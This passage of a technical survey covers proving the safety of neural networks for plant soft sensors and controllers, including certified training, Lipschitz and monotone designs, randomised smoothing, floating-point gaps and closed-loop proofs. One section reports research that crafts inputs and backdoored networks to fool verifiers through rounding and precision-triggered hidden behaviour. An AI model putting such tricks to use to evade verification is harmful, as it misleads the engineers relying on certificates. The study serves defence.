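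Each AD-CERT student has the same architecture as its teacher, so the gap between them is the clearest measure of the accuracy given up for easier certification. The students' ordinary accuracy was lower by 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nine at 2/255 and seven on Tiny ImageNet, but by less than one point on MNIST. The loss therefore depends heavily on the task and the size of the region. These gaps don't include any accuracy the teachers had already lost through training against attacks.

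The published figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same images they use for the final test. When the team tuned on separate images, every method did worse at 2/255. They also found that progress at 8/255 has stalled. Training on interval bounds alone, the oldest of the four methods, reached 35.35% certified accuracy after retuning, only half a percentage point behind AD-CERT.

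For networks trained in this way, a verifier tends to settle each image quickly or not at all. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208, and it did not change which CIFAR-10 networks came out best.

### Capping how fast the output can change

A function's Lipschitz constant *L* is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it:

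|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

Developers who know *L* barely need a verifier. For the toy network, *L* is 2 when distance means the largest change in any one input. At every operating point, the inputs can therefore each change by up to 0.2/2 = 0.1 without moving the output by more than 0.2. *L* can also be used to prove the limit of 2.5. The output at the centre of the domain is 0 and no point in the domain is more than 1 away from it, so *y* is at most 2.

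Finding *L* is the hard part. The simplest method is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the toy network, *x*₁ + *x*₂ can change by twice as much as either input, ReLU never enlarges a change, and adding the two neurons can double it again. The product is 4, twice the true value. With *L* = 4, the limit on *y* is also 4, which is as useless as the limit from interval arithmetic, and for the same reason.

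The excess can grow with every layer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the product is usually far too high for an ordinary network, so developers design layers for which it is accurate. Most of these designs use Euclidean (straight-line) distance and orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. The toy network's first layer happens to be an orthogonal matrix scaled by √2. Its output layer also has a constant of √2, so the product is 2, which is exact for Euclidean distance.

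Developers can add a penalty to the loss that keeps the weights close to orthogonal, but this doesn't guarantee that they are exactly orthogonal. To ensure that, they can compute the weights with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, or use a training step that moves only between orthogonal matrices. Another approach divides each matrix by its largest stretching factor. The usual algorithm for estimating that factor approaches it from below, so stopping early makes *L* too small and the certificates overstate the network's robustness.

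ReLUs are a poor fit for such networks. The slope of |*x*| is never steeper than 1, but a network that computes it as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) has layer constants whose product is 2. GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs, solves this problem. The first layer turns *x* into the pair *x*/√2 and −*x*/√2, GroupSort puts the larger first, and the output layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. The result is |*x*|, and every layer has a constant of 1.

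For a classifier, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·*L*, where *L* is the network's Lipschitz constant. Even a wide gap can't certify a radius if *L* is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to close it. The other network, with *L* = 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

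*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest networks of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million parameters, trained with extra computer-generated images, reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 classes, a version with two billion parameters reached 57.0% ordinary and 41.2% certified accuracy at the same radius. The best ImageNet figures at a radius of 1 were 41.0% and 22.4%.

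These scores are not comparable with those for certified training, because the radius limits the Euclidean size of the change to the whole image rather than the change to each value. If a change of 36/255 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by only 0.65/255. Likewise, if six sensors are each off by 0.05, the Euclidean distance is 0.12, so a certificate for a radius of 0.05 does not cover that case.

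A cap reduces accuracy when it is lower than the steepest slope in the real process. Suppose again that the toy network describes the impurity correctly, and that developers impose *L* = 1. Between the centre of the domain and *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, the true value rises by 2 but the capped estimate can rise by only 1, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 at one of the two points. A cap of 2 or more would allow a perfect estimate. Process engineers often have a rough idea of how strongly a quantity responds to temperature or flow, so they can choose a sensible cap more easily than someone who works with photographs.

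### Monotone by construction

The toy estimate never falls as temperature rises, because every weight between the temperature input and the output is positive. Developers can guarantee the same for any input by forbidding negative weights between that input and the output. But a ReLU network with this constraint cannot represent a response that rises and then levels off, as many process responses do.

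Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, describe a less restrictive method. They limit the slopes of a network *g* during training and add a straight-line term for each chosen input. If the slope of *g* in input *i* always lies between −λ and λ, then

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + λ*x*ᵢ

has a slope between 0 and 2λ, so it never falls as that input rises. Subtracting the term instead gives a function that never rises. The straight line is present from the start of training, so *g* learns whatever correction the data require.

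In the toy network, the slope in the flow direction is −1, 0 or 1. If more flow always dilutes the impurity, developers can subtract the flow, *x*₂, from the output and retrain with the same limit on the slope. The new slope always lies between −2 and 0, so it can't be positive, an error that could mislead a control loop.

This guarantee holds without running a verifier or specifying an input region. It also still holds after retraining, which is useful for soft sensors that engineers update regularly. Monotonicity also makes output limits easy to prove. If the estimate always rises with temperature and falls with flow, then within any box of input ranges it is highest at the highest temperature and lowest flow, so running the network once at that corner gives the exact maximum.

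Kitouni and colleagues applied their method to particle decays at CERN. It suits process plants at least as well, since physics often fixes the direction of an effect. But where an effect changes direction, as when a reaction yield rises to a peak and then falls, the network will be wrong on one side of the peak, however much data it is trained on.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses an existing network without modifying it. For each prediction, it runs the network many times with fresh random noise added to the inputs and returns the most common answer. If a fault detector outputs "normal" in nearly all the noisy runs, a small shift in the inputs cannot change the most common answer.

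Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability of the winning class under that noise. The answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and *R* is 0.58. At *p* = 0.5, the radius is zero. The formula works for any network, however large, because it uses only the network's answers.

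The certificate covers the averaged model, so a plant that runs the original network gets no guarantee. It is also statistical, because *p* can only be estimated from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 runs to choose the class and 10,000 to find a lower limit on *p*, with a 0.1% chance that this limit is too high. Even if all 10,000 runs give that class, the lower limit is only 0.9993, so with σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed 0.80. With 1,000 runs, it cannot exceed 0.62.

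*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls long running time the method's main weakness. Hu and colleagues add that most researchers test it on at most 1,000 images for this reason. Running time is a minor problem for a small soft sensor. The gas-to-liquids network has 171 parameters, so running it 10,000 times takes fewer than two million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second.

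The error rate is a bigger problem for a plant. A model that makes one prediction a minute makes 525,600 a year, so if each certificate has a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius, about 500 could be wrong every year. More samples can reduce the rate but never to zero. When a certificate is correct, though, it covers even the worst input inside the radius. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts error ranges around estimates, guarantees only that the ranges will contain the true value in a chosen share of future cases.

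### Smoothing a number instead of a class

A soft sensor outputs a number, so there is no majority to count. The program can return the mean of the noisy outputs instead. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, show how far the inputs can then move before the mean changes by more than a tolerance δ. If *C* is the variance of the noisy outputs, the radius is

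*R* = σ × √(ln(1 + δ²/*C*))

A network whose output varies little under noise therefore gets a larger radius. At *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = 0.2, the toy output is 2*x*₁, so noise with σ = 0.05 gives a variance of 0.01. For a tolerance of 0.2, the formula gives a radius of 0.063, while the true radius is 0.1. The formula's radius is smaller because it has to hold for every function with the same variance, including some much steeper than this one.

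Zhang and Frank tighten the result by also estimating the slope of the averaged model. In this example, the slope accounts for all the variance, and the radius rises to exactly 0.1. In practice, the variance and slope are estimates with a margin for error, so the radius would be slightly smaller. In their experiments on predicting how far handwritten digits had been rotated, using the slope gave clearly larger radii than the best earlier method.

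Other researchers use the median, as *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes. A few extreme outputs affect the median much less than they can affect the mean. If the inputs move by a distance σ, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy outputs, which are 0.9 and 1.1 for the toy network at the same point.

Averaging also changes the estimates. At *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 0, the toy network outputs 0, but every noisy run gives zero or more, so the mean rises to 0.28 with σ = 0.25. Smoothing rounds off the sharp creases in a function, which makes a soft sensor inaccurate there if the process being measured really has them. Less noise reduces this error but also shrinks the radius.

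### Little evidence from process data

Few published studies apply certified training to tabular, time-series or process data. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) uses interval bounds to train recurrent networks, but on sequences of words. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses tabular data on household electricity consumption. It bounds the damage from corrupted training records, but not from a faulty reading once the model is in use.

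Process engineers have made more use of Lipschitz limits. In *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, Tan and Wu (2023) trained networks to predict the behaviour of a simulated chemical reactor, and a controller used the predictions to plan ahead. When the training data were noisy, the controller performed better with the constrained networks than with ordinary ones. They explain that an ordinary network can fit the noise, which may make its Lipschitz constant several orders of magnitude larger. *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling* (2024) applies a similar limit to models of chemical processes and energy systems, and also restricts the network's shape to make optimisation faster.

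Claims that certifiable networks are too inaccurate for industry therefore rest mainly on tests on photographs, which differ from process data. A photograph has thousands of values that can all change at once, while most published process networks have fewer than ten inputs. Many physical quantities also respond smoothly, so capping the network's slope may remove little except noise. The reactor results even suggest that a cap can improve accuracy, although they come from a simulation.

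A classifier can ignore small changes in a picture of a car without losing accuracy, but a soft sensor has to respond when the process changes. If the impurity really rises by 0.2 when the temperature rises by 0.1, an accurate estimate cannot meet a requirement to change by at most 0.1. A different training method will not remove this loss of accuracy, because the requirement contradicts the process.

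Many plants can avoid giving up accuracy, because verifiers can often handle small networks that had only ordinary training. Certified training becomes worth trying when a verifier keeps timing out. The accuracy lost is easy to measure, since small surrogate models can train in seconds and engineers can compare the errors with ordinary and certified training on their own data.

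## Whether a proof about the model holds for the running software

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers, where every sum and product is exact. The program in the plant uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. A certificate can therefore be correct for the function *f* but wrong, usually by a tiny amount, for the running program.

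This can happen even in the toy soft sensor. In the hot region, where *x*₁ is at least 0.8, the exact minimum of *y* is 1.6, so a verifier could prove that *y* ≥ 1.6. But suppose the program uses single precision, a common 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. At *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.5, it computes:

- *h*₁ = 1.29999995
- *h*₂ = 0.30000001
- *y* = 1.5999999

The output is just below the proved minimum. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, the same inputs satisfy the limit. The engineers only asked for 1.5, so the error is harmless here.

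### The order of additions

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. Above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), single precision can store only every second whole number, so:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, adding 1 changes nothing because the sum rounds back to 16,777,216.

A neuron with 60 inputs adds 60 products, and different computers may add them in different orders. A simple program adds them from left to right, while a graphics processor splits the sum among many cores. Compilers and math libraries may also reorder operations for speed. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that an ONNX file does not necessarily fix the order, so the same file can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

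Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order of additions matters even for verifiers that handle their own rounding carefully, because limits computed for one order may not contain the result of another. Interval arithmetic is sound for the running program if it follows the program's exact order, precision and rounding rules, but few verifiers have this information.

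### Inputs and networks built to deceive a verifier

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding could produce wrong certificates for ordinary trained networks. Jia and Rinard started from images that MIPVerify had certified. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, and used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to being misclassified. They changed that image at random by up to 0.0000002 per pixel value until rounding errors changed its predicted class. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes.

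CROWN did not certify any of the dimmed digit images, because its bounds are looser and an image cannot pass by such a narrow margin. To make CROWN issue a false certificate, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well as the input.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) instead exploited rounding inside the verifier. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori's team built a network that caused numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver that MIPVerify uses. They also developed a way to insert a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that changes its answers when triggered.

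Szász and colleagues used this method to build backdoors triggered by the computer rather than the input. They added a neuron to a digit classifier that computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or the order of additions. The classifier was 98.11% accurate on machines that did not trigger the backdoor and 0.11% accurate on those that did. On one graphics processor, a backdoor was active when the program handled one image at a time and inactive when it handled ten at a time.

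The team tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected the easiest backdoor but missed the one triggered by precision and the hardest of those triggered by order. That last backdoor is weaker evidence of practical danger because it did not activate in any of the eight environments where the team ran it.

All these attacks require someone who wants the certificate to be wrong. Such a person is unlikely when a plant trains a soft sensor on its own data, but the threat is more serious when a network comes from an outside supplier.

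### Rounding in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters when nobody has tampered with the network. The study applied a certifier that works in exact arithmetic to three image classifiers and searched for certificates that fail when the network runs in single precision. It found them only for permitted input changes between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the sizes people use, from 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no false certificate for any test image.

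Murray then rigged the digit classifier by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In single precision, adding such a large number rounds away the small digits that carry the answer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now demonstrably false. For a similarly rigged classifier of colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were demonstrably false.

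If nobody has tampered with the network, process engineers can usually allow for rounding error by leaving a margin. In single precision, the toy network's rounding error is always below 0.0000003. An instrument error of 1% of the range can move its output by 0.04, over 100,000 times as much. If the plant needs *y* to stay below 2.5, a proof that it stays below 2.49 leaves ample room for rounding error. Jia and Rinard object that a margin gives no general guarantee, because an attacker can make the errors larger. Engineers can check their own network by comparing its single- and double-precision outputs at many inputs, which gives good evidence of the size of the error but not a proof.

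A monotonicity property needs an explicit margin for rounding error because the usual definition has none. Manino and colleagues give the example of the SoftSign activation, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which always rises with *x* in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 at *x* = 15 but 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.000003. This drop would not affect a control loop, but it makes a strict monotonicity property false. A better property would require that the output never fall by more than, say, 0.001 as the input rises.

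### Converting the network for the plant

Engineers often convert a network between training and use. They may export it to ONNX, reduce its precision to save memory, and rewrite it in C or in the language of a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs many plants' control programs. A certificate for the original network does not automatically cover the converted one.

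Export and translation usually change little. Manino and colleagues translated competition networks from ONNX to C and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still violated the property. The other two show that a verdict close to the limit may no longer hold after translation.

Reducing precision has a larger effect. Half precision, a 16-bit format, keeps only about three digits, and Murray found false certificates in this format for input changes of up to 0.009. Many small devices use 8-bit integers. If 256 levels cover the range from −1 to 1, rounding the inputs alone can move each one by 0.004 and the toy output by 0.008. Engineers should therefore verify the reduced network itself, or prove that its outputs stay close to the original's. Integer sums, however, are exact in any order unless they overflow, and Jia and Rinard suggest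 using integers to make the verifier and the program match exactly.

A PLC's library may compute activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid differently from the training software. A programmer might also replace them with a lookup table, whose errors can be much larger than rounding errors. But a PLC usually runs one fixed program in a fixed order, so the reordering that Szász and colleagues exploited is less of a concern.

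Mistakes such as swapping two inputs or leaving out an offset are probably a bigger risk than rounding. Comparing the outputs of the original and converted networks on a few thousand inputs would catch most of them.

### Verifying the code itself

Another option is to verify the final program directly. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary C code, including its rounding, and engineers at CERN have tried it on PLC code for a neural network. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs with known correct verdicts, giving each tool 15 minutes of processor time per program.

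| What the program contains | Correct verdicts, average tool | Wrong verdicts, average tool |
|---|---|---|
| One small network layer | 42% | 4% |
| One activation function | 25% | 16% |
| One function from the C mathematical library | 16% | 14% |
| A whole network built for the test | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| A controller network from VNN-COMP | 3% | 0% |
| A probability-density network from VNN-COMP | 0% | 0% |

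The most successful tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 programs, and most of the whole networks among them were tiny. In one group, ten of the 16 networks it solved had layers four neurons wide.

Many tools did not support functions such as tanh. Supplying C implementations of these functions did not clearly improve results overall, partly because the tools then had more code to analyse. Later versions of the tools have not improved steadily either. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

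Network verifiers can handle far larger networks than tools that verify the running program, so for now a plant will achieve more by verifying the model with a margin and testing the converted program against the model.

### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier is a large program and can contain ordinary bugs, and a margin may not cover the errors they cause. These bugs are hard to spot because nobody knows the right answer when one tool reports a proof that no other tool can produce or refute.

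Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *SoundnessBench* by building networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct answers wherever an attack was likely to search. This produced 26 networks with 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find.

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all reported false properties as proved for some networks. The first two shared a bug because both used the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds. For layers that average neighbouring values, the library assumed that the averaging windows never overlapped, and it silently gave wrong bounds when they did. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's errors included "proving" all ten false properties of one tanh network, and their cause is still unknown.

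No tool produced a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks, which are the simplest design in the set and the closest to many process networks. This is encouraging, but it covers only four networks and 31 counterexamples. A second verifier is a better check on the first if the two do not share their main library.

Verifiers still give wrong answers in VNN-COMP, despite the heavy penalty for them. On the regular track in 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 errors, 55 of them from SobolBox. When they applied a tolerance of one millionth to counterexamples, the total rose to 495, including 437 from SobolBox and two from PyRAT.

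But the tolerance meant that one tool could correctly prove a property while another found a "counterexample" that violated it only within the tolerance. In 2026, the organisers stopped using such borderline counterexamples to mark proofs as wrong. Ladner and colleagues list 955 errors for Agate, an early prototype, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not every error was a false proof. Alongside its one error, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances.

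### Outward rounding and checkable proofs

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness. This kind of rounding loosens the bounds slightly at every step, and in low precision the looseness can add up. When Murray tested an existing verifier, ERAN, its single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers.

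Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding but can be very slow. For one photograph classifier, computing the Lipschitz bounds exactly took tens of hours, while Murray's method, which uses double precision and tracks the rounding error, took 19.5 seconds.

Murray's certifier also accounts for rounding in the running network by adding a separate allowance to each certificate. On five of six models, this reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6 percentage points. On the sixth, which classifies colour photographs, the share fell from 46% to 19%. The model whose data is most like a plant's uses 28 numerical measurements from particle physics. Its share fell from 82.9% to 76.8%, but recovered to 81.6% when the certifier also ran the network in double precision. The method does not yet handle tanh or sigmoid, because computing them introduces additional rounding.

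A verifier can guard against its own bugs by writing out a proof that a much smaller program checks step by step. For the toy limit of 2.5, the proof would list the three cases from branch and bound and the inequality that settles each one. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. This check would not depend on how the verifier chose the cases, so if a bug in the search led to a false proof, the checker would reject it and only time would be lost.

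Producing a checkable proof takes extra computing and storage, since a search that ends with a million cases needs a proof that covers all of them. Existing proof-producing tools are also tied to particular verifiers, as Zhou and colleagues note. VNN-COMP's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof usually applies to exact arithmetic, so engineers would also need to leave a margin for rounding.

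## Guarantees for a network that controls a plant

A controller works in a closed loop, where its output changes the plant and the plant's new state becomes the controller's next input. A certificate for the network alone covers a single pass through it, but the plant has to stay safe over many passes.

Suppose a tank's temperature is *x*(*t*) away from its target at step *t*, in scaled units, and a controller adds or removes heat *u*(*t*):

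*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + 0.5*u*(*t*)

A network that computes *u* = −*x* halves the deviation at every step, and a verifier can prove that its output stays between −1 and 1 whenever *x* does. The verifier could prove the same bound for a faulty network that computes *u* = *x*, which multiplies the deviation by 1.5 at every step, so that a deviation of 1 grows to about 58 after ten steps. Checking for monotonicity, meaning that *u* falls as *x* rises, would reveal this fault. A network that computes *u* = −5*x* would pass that check too, but it overshoots so far that the deviation again grows by half at every step.

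Small errors can also build up. If each step adds an error of up to *d* and multiplies the existing error by up to *L*, the total after *n* steps is at most

*d*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹)

With *d* = 0.01 and ten steps, this is 0.02 for *L* = 0.5, 0.1 for *L* = 1 and 0.26 for *L* = 1.2. The same small network error can therefore be harmless in one plant and serious in another.

### Keeping track of what depends on what

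Interval arithmetic gives very loose limits when it follows a loop in the obvious way, computing a range for *x*, then for *u*, then for the next *x*, and so on. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does *u*, and interval arithmetic then puts *x* + 0.5*u* between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the limit is about 58, while the true deviation is at most about 0.001. The limit is so loose because the range of *u* leaves out the fact that *u* always opposes *x*. The faulty network *u* = *x* has the same range, and for that network 58 is the correct limit.

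A zonotope keeps the connection, because *x* and *u* share the same ε terms. A ReLU network can compute −*x* as ReLU(−*x*) − ReLU(*x*). With *x* between −1 and 1, both neurons are unstable, and the parallel lines used earlier for zonotopes give

*u* = −*x* + ε₂/4 − ε₃/4

*x* + 0.5*u* = 0.5*x* + ε₂/8 − ε₃/8

The new limit is 0.75, which is above the true value of 0.5, but it now shrinks by a quarter at each step and reaches 0.056 after ten. Star sets can give the exact answer for all ten steps by splitting at *x* = 0 into two cases, because *u* is exactly −*x* on each side. In a less convenient loop, every step can split each piece again, and the number of pieces may grow quickly.

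Most plants are nonlinear, so tools also need a way to follow curves. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. Suppose the tank's equation has an extra term, 0.1*x*². Starting from *x*₀, the state after two steps is

0.25*x*₀ + 0.075*x*₀² + 0.01*x*₀³ + 0.001*x*₀⁴

A second-order Taylor model keeps the first two terms and replaces the others with an interval of ±0.011. Polynomial zonotopes work similarly, using products of the ε terms.

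Boxes can also work if the tool combines the network with the plant's equations before it computes ranges. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) treats the box's lower and upper limits as the state of a larger system, so a single simulation of that system gives a valid box at every moment.

### Reachable sets over a fixed horizon

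One family of proofs follows all possible states forward for a fixed time. Let *g* be the plant model, *f* the network, *U* the set of unsafe states and *R*₀ the set of starting states. The tool computes sets *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, such that

for all *x* in *R*ₜ, *g*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) lies in *R*ₜ₊₁

and checks that no set up to *R*_T overlaps *U*. Each step is an ordinary verification problem in which the function includes the plant as well as the network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write both as a single chain of simple operations, such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN then bounds the next state over a box. Real plants also move between the controller's actions, so many tools cover the states in between.

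ARCH-COMP is an annual competition that tests tools on such problems, though its organisers deliberately do not rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. Each network had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. In the table, "proved" and "refuted" mean that at least one tool reached that answer.

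| Benchmark | States | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 | 10 | Three cases proved, five refuted |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 10 or 20 | Proved for all three controllers |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | One controller proved, one refuted |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 30 | Proved for both controllers |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unsolved |
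| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Proved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | Proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | Proved |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Refuted |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Proved |

The collision-avoidance results are weaker than they look because the tools assumed a fixed rule for how hard the pilot accelerates, instead of covering every acceleration the pilot could choose.

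The number of states does not explain which problems remained unsolved. The cart-pole problem has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each state was cut to 40% of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps loosen the bounds. This matters for process plants, since a controller that acts once a minute takes 480 steps in an eight-hour shift. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the docking problem to the curved safety limit, although CORA's reachable set also grew out of control while its simulations looked stable.

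Verification was feasible for the quadrotor, which has twelve states, but sometimes took a lot of computation. CORA proved the required property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one-hundredth as wide in each direction.

On the obstacle-avoidance problem, CORA took 412 seconds for the controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds for one of the same size that its developers had trained on sets of states instead of single points.

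The model must also include the controller's timing, as the single pendulum shows. Three tools proved the pendulum's property for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The property is false for a controller that responds continuously, which is the only kind immrax can model. A plant that changes how often its controller runs would therefore need a new proof.

### Proofs with no time limit

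A reachable-set proof normally covers only a finite number of steps. The second family of proofs avoids this limit by proving a property of a single step that can be applied repeatedly.

A Lyapunov function *V* is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, a bit like stored energy. If it always falls by at least a fixed fraction κ, the plant must settle at the target:

*V*(*g*(*x*, *f*(*x*))) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*)

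For the tank, *V* = *x*² works. The next state is 0.5*x*, so *V* falls to 0.25*x*², and this single calculation shows that the condition holds with κ = 0.75 at every future step.

In most plants the condition holds only near the target, and verifiers need a box to search. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box *B* and a level ρ, and check that

for all *x* in *B*, either *V*(*x*) ≥ ρ, or *V*(*g*(*x*, *f*(*x*))) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*) and *g*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) lies in *B*.

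If this is true, any state that starts in the box with *V* below ρ stays in that region and converges to the target. *V* can itself be a neural network, in which case the verifier analyses the plant, the controller and *V* together. At the target both sides of the inequality are zero, so the verifier cannot prove it there with loose bounds. Tools therefore allow a small tolerance, or leave out a small region around the target and prove that the state enters it and stays. That is usually enough for a plant that only has to hold a temperature within a band.

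A barrier function *h* proves only that the plant stays safe, not that it settles. It must be negative in every unsafe state. In a plant that changes continuously, it must also satisfy

for all *x* with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, the rate of change of *h* is at least −α*h*(*x*)

where α is a positive constant. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) calls Lyapunov stability a relatively strong guarantee because it also ensures convergence. Plant engineers may often need only the weaker one, for example that a reactor never exceeds a temperature limit.

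If *h* is a network, the verifier has to bound its slopes as well as its values, because the rate of change of *h* is the sum of its slope in each state variable times that variable's rate of change. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues extended CROWN-style bounds to these slopes for tanh and other activations. They verified six barrier networks for systems with two to four state variables. Most had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the largest had layers of 128, 256 and 128. Five took less than three minutes on a modest graphics card. The sixth took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions. The method was over 300 times as fast as dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, on two problems that both could finish.

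Control barrier functions prove that some permitted control action keeps the system safe, but not that a particular neural controller will output that action. They therefore suit runtime safety filters, which correct a controller's action before it reaches the plant. To certify the controller itself, the verifier must check the barrier condition using the network's own output instead of the best available action.

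Somebody also has to find *V* or *h*. If a check fails, the controller may still be safe, because the fault may lie in the candidate function. Fink and colleagues consider the approach attractive for tasks such as temperature regulation, but describe constructing valid functions for large networks as an open research problem.

### A drug-dosing controller that never overdoses

Sometimes a much simpler one-step property is enough. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) built a network that chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, so they wanted to prove that its concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit *C*, however long treatment lasts. The network has five inputs (concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and 192 ReLUs in two hidden layers, comparable in size to many networks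 used in industrial processes.

In their model of the body, the effect of each dose rises to a peak and then fades. Let *k* be the peak rise in concentration per unit of drug, and let *f*(*c*) be the dose that the network gives at concentration *c*, with the other inputs held fixed. The property is

for all *c* from 0 to *C*, *c* + *k* × *f*(*c*) ≤ *C*

For example, if the limit is 10 and a unit of drug adds at most 0.5, the network may give at most 4 units when the concentration is 8. By the next dose, the effects of all earlier doses have peaked and can only fall. The concentration is therefore still within the limit, and the same argument applies to that dose.

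Marabou checked the property for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms. It cannot handle the exponential curves in the drug model or an unlimited number of doses, so Sirman and colleagues proved that part in Rocq, a proof assistant, or program that checks every step of a proof written by a person. Another program, Vehicle, translated one specification for both tools, so the Rocq proof relied on the same property that Marabou checked.

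The result depends on several assumptions. The model treats the body as one well-mixed volume, and its constants must be known for each patient. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. The formula for total concentration adds up only the doses the controller has given, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start. The property rules out only overdoses, and the team did not evaluate how well the network would treat an infection.

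Process plants have similar tasks, such as adding a reagent in separate shots. Sirman and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other systems whose response has a single highest peak. They also warn that deriving and proving such properties takes a lot of time, which makes the approach less appealing where safety does not depend on the result.

### A controller for a stirred-tank reactor

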